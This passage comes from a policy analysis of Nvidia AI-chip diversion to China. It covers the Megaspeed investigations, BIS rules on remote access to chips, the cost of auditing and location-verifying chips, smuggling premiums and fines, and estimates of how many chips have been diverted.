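Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia products after Nvidia refused to sell to it, according to a Bloomberg finding relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. At roughly $50,000 each, the price implied by the Hong Kong shipment described earlier, $787 million would buy nearly 16,000 chips. Some may have come from orders already under way, and others from sellers that had stock. The imports are not evidence that anyone later diverted the chips, but they do show that a chip maker's own blacklist can do little to stop a buyer when other companies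 sell its products.

The US government blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia did. The Treasury had pushed for a listing, and BIS announced one on 23 November 2026. During those 17 months, another seller with no reason for suspicion could still have supplied Megaspeed lawfully, unless the sale needed a licence for some other reason, such as a Chinese parent company.

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including several with Megaspeed in their names. The listing covers every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not find that diversion had occurred.

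Two details of the listing may help show who was behind the purchases. BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, and 7Road is also the name of a Chinese games company. A shared name doesn't prove common ownership, but a seller that noticed it should have asked whether the companies were connected. Another of the seven is a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes Apex as a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, and reports billion-dollar prepayments linked to rented AI computing. If that is right, the payments could be ordinary rent paid in advance, or payment for chips that Megaspeed bought for someone else. Investigators would need the contracts to tell which.

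The Super Micro indictment of 8 December 2026 contains the most specific public allegation of smuggling, that the conspirators diverted servers partly for Megaspeed and its customers. If prosecutors prove this, the question of lawful renting will not arise for those servers, because they will have left the region. The charges are against individuals, not Megaspeed, and no court has ruled on them.

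### What Nvidia says it believed

Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also wrote that he had seen the recent reports, wanted to find out the truth and would have Nvidia continue to investigate.

He may well have been sincere, but the company's legal position also depends on what its employees knew and when. Before May 2025, Nvidia could perhaps treat Megaspeed as one more fast-growing cloud company. Once federal investigators had asked for its sales records, Nvidia had a strong reason to examine the customer closely, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. It is harder to assess the sales before then and what Nvidia told its distributors and server makers afterwards.

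Jensen Huang's personal ties to Alice Huang, which Hendrix describes as undisclosed, may have affected those checks. Compliance staff cannot allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about, and if they do know, they may hesitate to block a customer close to the chief executive. A headline for another story, shown in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, alleges that the ties enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Jensen Huang denied giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, but his written statement did not address whether the relationship influenced Nvidia's review of Megaspeed.

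Accounts of her role also differ. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she made out, while the joint statement calls her Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia may have had grounds for its view, but a seller that is unsure who runs a customer this large has not finished checking that customer.

### The dispute over the Commerce inquiry

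In November 2026 The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted Commerce's investigators in August 2025 about their inquiry into Megaspeed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises the allegations. The lawyer emailed BIS staff, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted Nvidia to approach them. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later in 2025, Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

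YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that after the lawyer called Kessler, investigators were ordered to clear any contact with Nvidia through him. Commerce has not said who gave the order. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), insiders accuse the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his deputies of obstructing chip-smuggling investigations more widely. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI.

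A Commerce spokesperson said that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and acting "strictly by the book". In the joint statement, the two departments credited Lutnick's leadership and pointed to 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those charges do not show whether officials slowed this case. The departments did not mention the lawyer's contact or any restriction on speaking to Nvidia in the statement.

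The pause is the weaker part of the case against Commerce. Agencies often step back when prosecutors take over, and the lawyer's contact came before the pause but may not have caused it. The alleged order about contact with Nvidia would be more serious, though the evidence for it still comes from anonymous sources. Investigators need the chip maker's records to trace indirect sales, and they would get them more slowly if each request had to go through a senior political appointee.

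Singapore asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and said it had received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. That is discouraging, because American agents depend on Singapore's police for any search there.

In early December 2026 the main inquiries stood as follows:

| Who is investigating | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, with BIS | Possible crimes by Megaspeed | Open; no charges against the company announced |
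| Prosecutors in the Super Micro case | Alleged diversion of servers, partly for Megaspeed | Indictment widened on 8 December; trial due in March 2027 |
| Chairs of three House committees | Risk to national security | Asked Jensen Huang on 4 November for a closed briefing |
| Senior Democrats on Senate Finance and House Ways and Means | The administration's dealings with Nvidia | Opened on 12 November |
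| Senate Banking Committee | Nvidia's compliance and its sales to Megaspeed | Heard Huang on 3 December; its chairman demanded that Nvidia preserve its records |

Lutnick was due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

### When a Chinese company may rent American chips

At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He called this unacceptable, but it was apparently lawful for many years. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley infers in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that export controls did not bar data centres from serving customers in places where shipping the chips required a licence.

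The argument that renting out chips is not exporting them made sense when "export" meant sending something abroad, since the tenant receives only the results of a computation. It makes less sense if the aim is to limit China's ability to train AI models, because a model works just as well whether it is trained in Johor or Shanghai.

BIS first addressed remote users in January 2026, with conditions that apply only to licences for sending H200-class chips to China and Macau. The conditions therefore did not cover a data centre in Malaysia.

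The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply data centres that have Chinese tenants if the supplier knows of the tenants' use and the amount of computing power is "significant". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although it is BIS's own regulation.

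"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

In a simple case, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to a company in Shanghai without a licence under this rule, but not 800. The limit is lower for newer, faster chips. According to Morrison Foerster, operators must add up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which are networked to work as one. An operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting the work between two connected buildings.

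The rule sensibly makes operators responsible for later changes of use. A chip maker may not know who will rent its chips in two years, but the operator signs the rental contract. BIS also expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers and those customers' direct and indirect owners. Operators that already had such tenants must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them without risking future export restrictions.

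The legal status of past rentals is still disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about it "significant but contestable". A company like Megaspeed could presumably cite the 2009 opinion if the government objected only to its renting chips to Chinese tenants. The opinion would not help a company that had bought the chips as a front or sent them to China.

One exception to the licence requirement will be hard to police. It covers commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each visitor. The same chip can run a recommender system and then train a language model later the same day. An operator therefore has to know what its tenant is running to tell whether the exception applies, and this is usually what it knows least about.

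The Chip Security Act, still pending in early December, would not fill this gap. It would help verify where a chip is, but a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

### Auditing computing power

An auditor could check what an operator says about its tenants by comparing the computing power the operator has with the computing power it has billed. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a data centre with 2,000 H100s has 2,000 × 720 = 1,440,000 chip-hours that month.

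Suppose the operator's invoices account for 1,100,000 of these, and it attributes another 100,000 to repairs and its own work. That leaves 240,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 333 chips running all month. If the operator says nobody rented them, the auditor can check the electricity records, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load and much less when idle. At full load, 333 chips would use about 168,000 kilowatt-hours in the month, not counting cooling. If the building used that much more electricity than its declared work required, somebody was probably using the chips.

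The comparison also helps distinguish smuggling from renting. If an operator has invoices for 2,000 chips but its building has never drawn enough power to run more than 1,200, the auditor should ask to see the other 800.

Such an audit can find computing power that the operator has failed to record, but not a tenant recorded under a misleading name. If the Singapore software firm in the earlier example pays for 1,200 chips and uses only 300 itself, the data centre's accounts will still balance. To find out who uses the other 900, the auditor would have to examine the firm's customers too, and the firm's rental contract would have to allow this. A tenant's login location is weak evidence, since a company can route its traffic through an office in another country.

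The operator also keeps most of the records. An honest operator's billing records are reliable because the company loses money if they are wrong. But a front company could falsify its accounts, just as a dishonest buyer falsifies an end-user certificate. Data from the chips would be harder to falsify. Fleet Intelligence already reports each chip's power use and workload to Nvidia, so an auditor could compare those reports with the bills. This still wouldn't identify the tenant, and many foreign operators would dislike giving an American chip maker, or the US government, such a detailed picture of their business.

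A server stays in its rack for years, but a tenant can rent it for only a few days. An auditor who visits once a year therefore needs complete usage logs for the time since the last visit, because a list of current customers would omit tenants who have already left.

Auditors would not have to investigate everyone who rents a chip for an hour, though. If a tenant needs about 760 H100s to exceed the limit by itself, a data centre with 2,000 can have at most two such tenants at a time. An auditor can investigate two companies thoroughly, including who owns them, who pays their bills and whether they sublet. The auditor's main job after that is to look for smaller tenants that share an owner or a source of funding.

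## What deeper tracing would cost and who would pay

Nvidia could probably check the location of all its new AI chips for a couple of dollars each. Following the same chips through every resale would take much more work, because many companies would have to keep records, show them to auditors and answer questions. Tracing could also reduce sales if buyers disliked it enough to choose other chips. The industry's main objections are about these lost sales, which are much harder to estimate than the operating costs.

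### Recording every resale

Tracing a chip through paperwork requires every seller to record its serial number along with the buyer's name and the delivery address. Suppose an employee who costs $60 an hour takes ten minutes to scan the labels on an eight-chip server and fill in a form. Recording each sale then costs $10 per server, or $1.25 per chip. For the four sales in the earlier example of a server with five owners, the total would be $5 per chip, which is trivial next to a price of about $50,000, but it would be difficult to get all four sellers to keep the records.

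A chip maker can try to trace later sales through contracts. Nvidia could require a server maker to record its sales and to put the same requirement in its contracts with distributors, which would pass it on to resellers. But a company can generally enforce only its own contracts, so if a trader bought chips from a reseller and broke the requirement, Nvidia would have to rely on the reseller to act. The reseller would have to sue its own customer for the benefit of a company it may never have dealt with.

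*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) lists steps that some chip companies have taken beyond what the law requires, such as banning customers from reselling chips and regularly auditing distributors' sales data. Grunewald and Fist think these steps help but are unlikely to reduce smuggling dramatically, because most of it probably happens after distributors have sold the chips.

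Grunewald and Fist also propose that anyone who transfers more than 100 controlled items to a new foreign owner or location be required to tell BIS within a month, on a standard form. They expect the cost to be minor, because large sellers probably hold the information already and small ones make few enough sales to report by hand. They are probably right about the cost, but the threshold seems too high. A computer or circuit board containing AI chips counts as one item, so a sale of 100 eight-chip servers, worth some $40 million, would go unreported. At $10 a server, a much lower threshold would add little to sellers' costs.

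Verifying the records costs more than making them. An auditor may have to visit a reseller in another country and read invoices the reseller has promised to keep confidential. Data-protection law can slow the work further, because checks on a buyer's owners and directors involve personal details that many countries limit companies in sending abroad. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the full paper trail of every chip "would simply not be feasible". The random sample they suggest instead would be much cheaper, and they think AI language models could do much of the document review.

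### Why resellers guard their customer lists

A rule that made sellers name their customers to their suppliers could cost an honest reseller far more than the $10 for the form. Suppose a reseller buys a server for $400,000 and sells it to a hospital for $430,000. It may have spent months finding the hospital and working out what it needed. If the distributor learns the hospital's name, it can offer the hospital the next server for $415,000, and the reseller could lose $30,000 of gross profit. The distributor has the same worry about the server maker.

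Reporting to a central registry instead would avoid this loss, but resellers would have to trust BIS's ageing computers with a customer list that any competitor would want. Alternatively, an outside auditor could check the names and tell the supplier only whether it had found a problem.

Smugglers have other reasons for secrecy. *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 Caijing magazine article on the grey market in servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, reports that sellers in Shenzhen use middlemen to distance themselves from buyers, because they cannot tell real customers from competitors and fear that someone will report them.

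### The price of a location check

Delay-based location verification avoids most of this work because resellers don't have to report anything. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server range assumes a network of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

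In 2025 Nvidia expected to sell more than six million AI chips that year, The Economist reported. Spread over six million chips, the cost is:

- $2.5 million ÷ 6 million ≈ $0.42 per chip, for the cheapest server network alone;
- $13.5 million ÷ 6 million = $2.25 per chip, for the most expensive network plus the firmware.

Even the higher figure is less than 0.005% of the price of a $50,000 chip. If only a quarter of the chips went abroad and needed checking, that figure would rise to $9. It would fall as more chips from earlier years came under the scheme, because the same servers could check them too.

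These estimates may be too low. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of setting up a software scheme and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million, so the high estimate has already grown more than tenfold. The newer figures cover only firmware and servers, not the work of following up false alarms. If 1% of six million chips failed the check each year for innocent reasons, and each inquiry covered a server of eight chips, there would be 7,500 inquiries a year. At $500 each, they would cost $3.75 million, more than the cheapest server network. Still, even if the true cost were ten times the high estimate, it would be under $25 per chip.

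### Inspections, audits and delays

The cost of the other methods depends mostly on staff time. In the table, only the figures for location checks come from published estimates. The rest are illustrations that assume $60 an hour for a clerk, $800 a day for an analyst, auditor or data-centre employee, and $3 an hour in lost rent for an idle chip.

| Method | Work involved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a resale | Ten minutes per eight-chip server | $1.25 per chip |
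| Checking a buyer | One day per order | $1 per chip for 100 servers; $100 per chip for one |
| Location check | Firmware and landmark servers | $0.42 to $2.25 per chip |
| Video inspection | One day for an auditor and an employee | $0.16 per chip at a site with 10,000; $8 at a site with 200 |
| On-site inspection | Two inspectors for a week, $30,000 with travel | $3 per chip at a site with 10,000; $150 at a site with 200 |
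| Returning a chip | One week out of use | About $500, or $4,000 if the whole server stops |
| Auditing rentals | Ten days at a site with 2,000 chips | $4 per chip |

On these assumptions, the shortage of inspectors is a bigger obstacle to inspecting large data centres than money, since $3 per chip is not much more than the price of a location check. Small sites are much more expensive to inspect, and resellers' customers are probably more likely to have them.

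Compliance would also cost small resellers more per server than large ones. They could probably afford a day's work on each buyer, but they would need someone who understands the export rules. If a compliance officer costs $100,000 a year, that comes to $100 per server for a reseller that sells 1,000 servers a year and $20,000 per server for one that sells five. The higher figure is two-thirds of the gross profit in the hospital example. Some small resellers would share an adviser, and others would leave the business. Having fewer resellers would make chips easier to trace but give honest customers less choice.

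Delays can cost more than the checks. Suppose a data-centre company borrows at 8% a year to buy 50 servers at $550,000 each, roughly the factory price that Caijing gives for a B300 server. If a check delays delivery by 30 days, the company pays about $180,000 in interest over that time, or $450 per chip. That is 200 times the high estimate for a location check, and the company also loses a month's rent. Buyers therefore have reason to prefer checks that run while the chips are working.

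None of these methods suits the cheap parts found in Russian drones. Spending $1.25 to record the sale of a $1 component would more than double its cost, and a simple power regulator has no network connection, so a server could not time its reply. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) wrote that the industry ships more than a trillion semiconductors a year and that on-chip mechanisms were highly unlikely to be able to track them. That is surely right for a trillion chips, since even one-cent records would cost $10 billion a year. But Nvidia's six million AI chips are only about one in 167,000 of those.

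### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The association was more concerned about how foreign buyers would react. It told BIS that on-chip mechanisms would have effects well beyond their design cost, because buyers would worry about privacy and American surveillance. It also said that many foreign customers were already choosing non-American parts to avoid delays and future restrictions, including customers the rules did not directly affect. More than 80% of American chip sales are overseas, so a loss of trust there could do a lot of damage. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) repeated the warning and called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven".

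At the high estimate, location checks would cost $13.5 million in the first year, or $2.25 for each of six million chips, which is hard to describe as "costly." But the argument about trust does not depend on the price of the checks. At $50,000 per chip, losing 270 sales would reduce Nvidia's revenue by as much as the whole first-year cost of the scheme. Losing 1% of its sales would reduce revenue by $3 billion.

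A loss that large seems unlikely for now. Grunewald and Fist argued in 2025 that American demand was strong enough for Nvidia to redirect chips from risky foreign buyers to domestic ones, and it could do the same with chips that wary buyers refused. They estimated Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 95%. A rule that covered every American chipmaker would give AMD no advantage, and the Chinese alternatives were slower and in shorter supply. But if supply catches up with demand, or Chinese chips improve enough, a buyer in Malaysia will have more choice and the industry's objection will be stronger.

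DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but objects to a government mandate because it would give the impression of American control. Nvidia has since made this distinction less important by requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, partly for BIS audits. A buyer who fears the US government has reason to dislike that requirement too. If the neoclouds keep buying from Nvidia, that will be good evidence that most customers will accept location checks.

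### Why a cheap check may not happen

A chip maker would pay for the location check and risk losing sales. The public would get most of the benefit, fewer chips reaching China's military, but the maker could not charge anyone for it. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shenzhen. So even at $2.25 per chip, a company considering only its own profits might decide against the check.

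Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit" (quoted in Grunewald and Fist). This is partly true, because smuggling can lead to wider export restrictions, such as those BIS imposed on five countries in November 2026. But those restrictions affect every American chip maker and may come years later, while a lost order hurts one company immediately.

Nvidia has also called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may well be true as a share of revenue, since the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025 would be 0.4% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2025. But $510 million could buy around 10,000 chips. And if diverted sales matter so little to Nvidia, it would lose little revenue by preventing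 them.

Competition also discourages any one distributor from demanding the name of every end user, because resellers that guard their customer lists would buy from another. A rule for all distributors would solve this problem. Nvidia could impose one itself, since few distributors would want to lose access to its chips.

Jensen Huang told the Senate that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). McGuire thinks the hearings showed the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out exactly how many chips went to which data centres. Working out where the chips went will probably cost far more than keeping records at the time would have, and taxpayers will pay for much of it.

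For a long time BIS was unwilling to require tracking. In March 2024 its head, Alan Estevez, said someone would first have to "show that it's workable", according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*. The condition was reasonable, but chip makers had little reason to meet it while nobody required tracking.

The official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act does not settle the dispute either, because it gives almost no information about the cost of the security features to which the industry objects. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) examined whether the bill would impose mandates on private companies. It excluded security features that companies need for an export licence, because the law does not presume that BIS will grant one. It counted requests for information from companies that need no licence, and expected those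 to cost little.

Some companies would profit from a mandate. NBC News reported that GeoComply, which sells location-verification technology, signed a letter in June 2026 supporting the bill. Its view of the costs deserves as much scepticism as the Semiconductor Industry Association's.

### Resale premiums and fines

The extra money from diversion goes to smugglers and their middlemen. An industry executive told The Economist that banned Nvidia chips sold at a markup of 30% to 50% in mid-2025. Prices have since risen sharply. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported in November that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server. The table converts Caijing's earlier prices at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate its article implies.

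| Date | Goods | Price in China | Multiple of US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Banned Nvidia chips | Not given | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| April 2026 | B300 server | $0.8 million to $1.0 million | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | More than $2.5 million | About 4.6 |
| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

The B300 figures are mostly asking prices, and Caijing describes a market full of fraud. One middleman spent almost two months looking for deals in Shenzhen without completing a sale.

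A smuggler has to weigh the premium against the chance of punishment. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction. If a smuggler sells a server for *k* times what it cost, the gain is (*k* − 1) times the cost and the maximum fine is 2*k* times the cost. The expected fine cancels out the gain if the chance of paying it is at least:

(*k* − 1) ÷ 2*k*

At the 2025 markup of about 40%, *k* is 1.4 and BIS would have to catch 14% of smugglers for fines to be enough on their own. At October's price, *k* is 4.6 and the share rises to 39%. This calculation leaves out the smuggler's expenses and the possibility of prison, but it also assumes that BIS collects every fine. If BIS collected from only one in five of the smugglers it caught, because the others were shell companies abroad, it would have to catch 71% of smugglers at the 2025 markup. At October's price it would have to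 catch 196%, which is impossible, so fines could not be enough on their own.

Stricter enforcement can also increase the premium. Prices of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). Chinese buyers presumably got fewer chips for their money, which is the controls' purpose, but anyone who could still get a shipment through earned more.

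AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a check can be worth having even if smugglers can sometimes evade it, because early signs of suspicious activity would raise their risk of getting caught. The argument is strongest for companies with something to lose. A real data-centre company that wants next year's chips has good reason to keep track of its servers, but a shell company costs only a few thousand dollars to set up, and its owners can abandon it after one shipment.

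Grunewald and Fist argue that better enforcement could pay for itself. In 2025 they calculated that penalties for 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, or about $58,000 per chip, would cover a $122 million increase in BIS's budget. The administration's latest request would raise the budget by $259 million from its 2024 level, so at that rate BIS would need penalties for about 4,500 chips a year. It can collect such sums from established companies, and Applied Materials' $252 million penalty alone would nearly cover the increase. But BIS cannot count on a case like that every year, and shell companies will seldom pay, so taxpayers will probably bear some of the cost.

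### Rewarding sellers of traceable chips

The government could also give sellers a commercial reason to make their chips traceable. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that companies in certain countries could receive only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, but up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, such as location checks. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. At $25,000 per chip, a price inferred from Burga's figures, the extra 1,500 chips would be worth $37.5 million in sales to each customer. At $2.25 per chip, checking their location would cost at most $3,375.

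Burga's proposal would have changed an exemption for the middle tier of countries under the now-withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule. The same idea could work with the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries. If BIS promised to decide on applications for traceable chips within two weeks, buyers might ask for location checks themselves, because delays are so expensive for them.

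Congress seems more likely to impose a mandate. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* reported that the House had included the Chip Security Act in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed another export-control measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill.

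Burga warns that blanket requirements could backfire if they force companies to use features that are not yet commercially viable, but considers requiring delay-based location checks reasonable. A mandate would also stop American chip makers from competing for customers who want to avoid the checks. The makers would pay for the firmware and servers at first, and could easily add a few dollars to the price of a $50,000 chip, but they would have to absorb any lost sales.

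## How many chips are diverted, and what that does to the controls

Whether tracing is worth a few dollars per chip and perhaps some lost sales depends on how many chips are diverted. Mollman reported that by December 2026 even Jensen Huang accepted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, so the argument is now mostly about the number. Nobody can count these chips directly, because smugglers hide their sales and the makers' records stop too early. Researchers have to estimate the number from known cases, or from traces of the trade in Chinese marketplaces, contracts and customs data.

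*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many chips are diverted. Epoch estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, and gave this range a 90% chance of containing the true figure. A newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. The median estimate was 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

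### An estimate from known cases

A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then be sold to a buyer in China. Epoch therefore made two estimates of how many chips are smuggled, one for each end of the trade, which should roughly agree.

For the first, it listed the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, with 111,000, make up almost 90% of that computing power.

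The Megaspeed figure of roughly 50,000 chips is the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips may be in China, but they could also be in storage or with a lawful buyer.

Because some allegations are false or exaggerated, Epoch then assumed that the reports were about 80% accurate overall and discounted the two largest cases further. For Super Micro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it allowed for anything from none to all of the 50,000 chips. Epoch also corrected for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption is that about 25% of diverted computing power has been detected.

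A rough version of the calculation, using middle values, looks like this:

- 141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 for the smaller cases ≈ 191,000
- 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for each uncertain quantity. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

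Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. If 80% of diversion has been detected, the rough calculation gives 190,000, and if only 10% has, it gives 1.5 million. (Epoch's text gives the likely range as 10% to 80%, though a note gives 10% to 60%.) Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch reasoned by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where it puts detection at 25% and 33%. It reasonably expected a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments.

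This estimate may be too high for two reasons. A scheme worth billions of dollars is presumably easier to notice than one worth a few million, so multiplying the biggest cases by four may exaggerate how much remains hidden. Epoch also treated Megaspeed and the main buyer in the Super Micro case as separate companies with separate suppliers. If prosecutors are right that the Super Micro conspirators diverted servers partly for Megaspeed, Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

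### An estimate from the sellers

The second estimate starts with sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal. The sellers want customers to find them, so reporters can find them too. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips.

Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, with a typical seller selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US government had restricted Nvidia's H20 and the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips. One dealer reportedly sold about $400 million worth.

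Using middle values for 2024, Epoch's estimate starts with 75 sellers of 1,600 chips each, who would have sold 120,000 chips. Epoch estimated that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 146,000. The full simulation for both years gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

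Estimates based on online listings are weak because they rely on sellers' own claims. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank that published Grunewald and Fist's study, counted 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. That implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Caijing's account of fraud and layers of middlemen in the Shenzhen market suggests one reason for caution. If five brokers advertise the same servers, adding up the listings would count those servers five times.

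### How far the two estimates agree

Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the one based on known cases. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the higher estimate, because a very large result from either estimate pulls the average up.

Averaging also narrows the range. The combined lower limit, 290,000, is above the lower limit of either estimate. This would be justified if the two estimates' errors were independent, but both rely on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's range. Epoch called it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, but the estimate from known cases alone implies roughly a one-in-five chance that it does not.

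Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch borrowed much of their method for counting sellers.

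Even so, a total in the hundreds of thousands seems more likely than not. The known cases would be hard to explain if only a few thousand chips had reached China, unless the charges against the Super Micro defendants are largely wrong.

### Contracts and customs records

A study that C4ADS (2026) published in September arrived at far smaller numbers by counting only what it could find in documents. It describes three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users:

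| Route | Records | What C4ADS found |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by universities and research institutions | Chinese procurement contracts, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China | Trade data, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million |
| Companies with opaque ownership | Corporate records on Megaspeed | $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025, by a company whose owners may have ties to China |

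The $4.6 billion is the value of Megaspeed's imports, not of diverted chips, so it does not belong in a total. The other two routes total $15.1 million. Epoch's median for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips. At $30,000 each, roughly the average price in the university contracts, they would be worth $14 billion, over 900 times the total for those two routes.

The two results are compatible because C4ADS examined about six months of government contracts and counted a chip only if a document named it. A private company that buys 2,000 chips from a broker in Shenzhen will not publish a tender, and a customs form may list only a "server". C4ADS wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

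The great advantage of C4ADS's method over Epoch's simulation is that it identifies users by name. C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents with The New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. The C4ADS briefing on the contracts reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for what the institute called a communications management platform. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Minzu University of China, which specialises in ethnic minorities, bought a facial recognition server for "smart" classrooms.

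A contract does not prove that anyone broke the law. Nvidia could sell A100s freely in China until October 2022, so a reseller might have old stock. One of the briefing's examples, from Shanghai Maritime University, is a tender that had not yet led to a purchase. An investigator would need a particular chip's serial number and the invoices to show that the chip arrived illegally.

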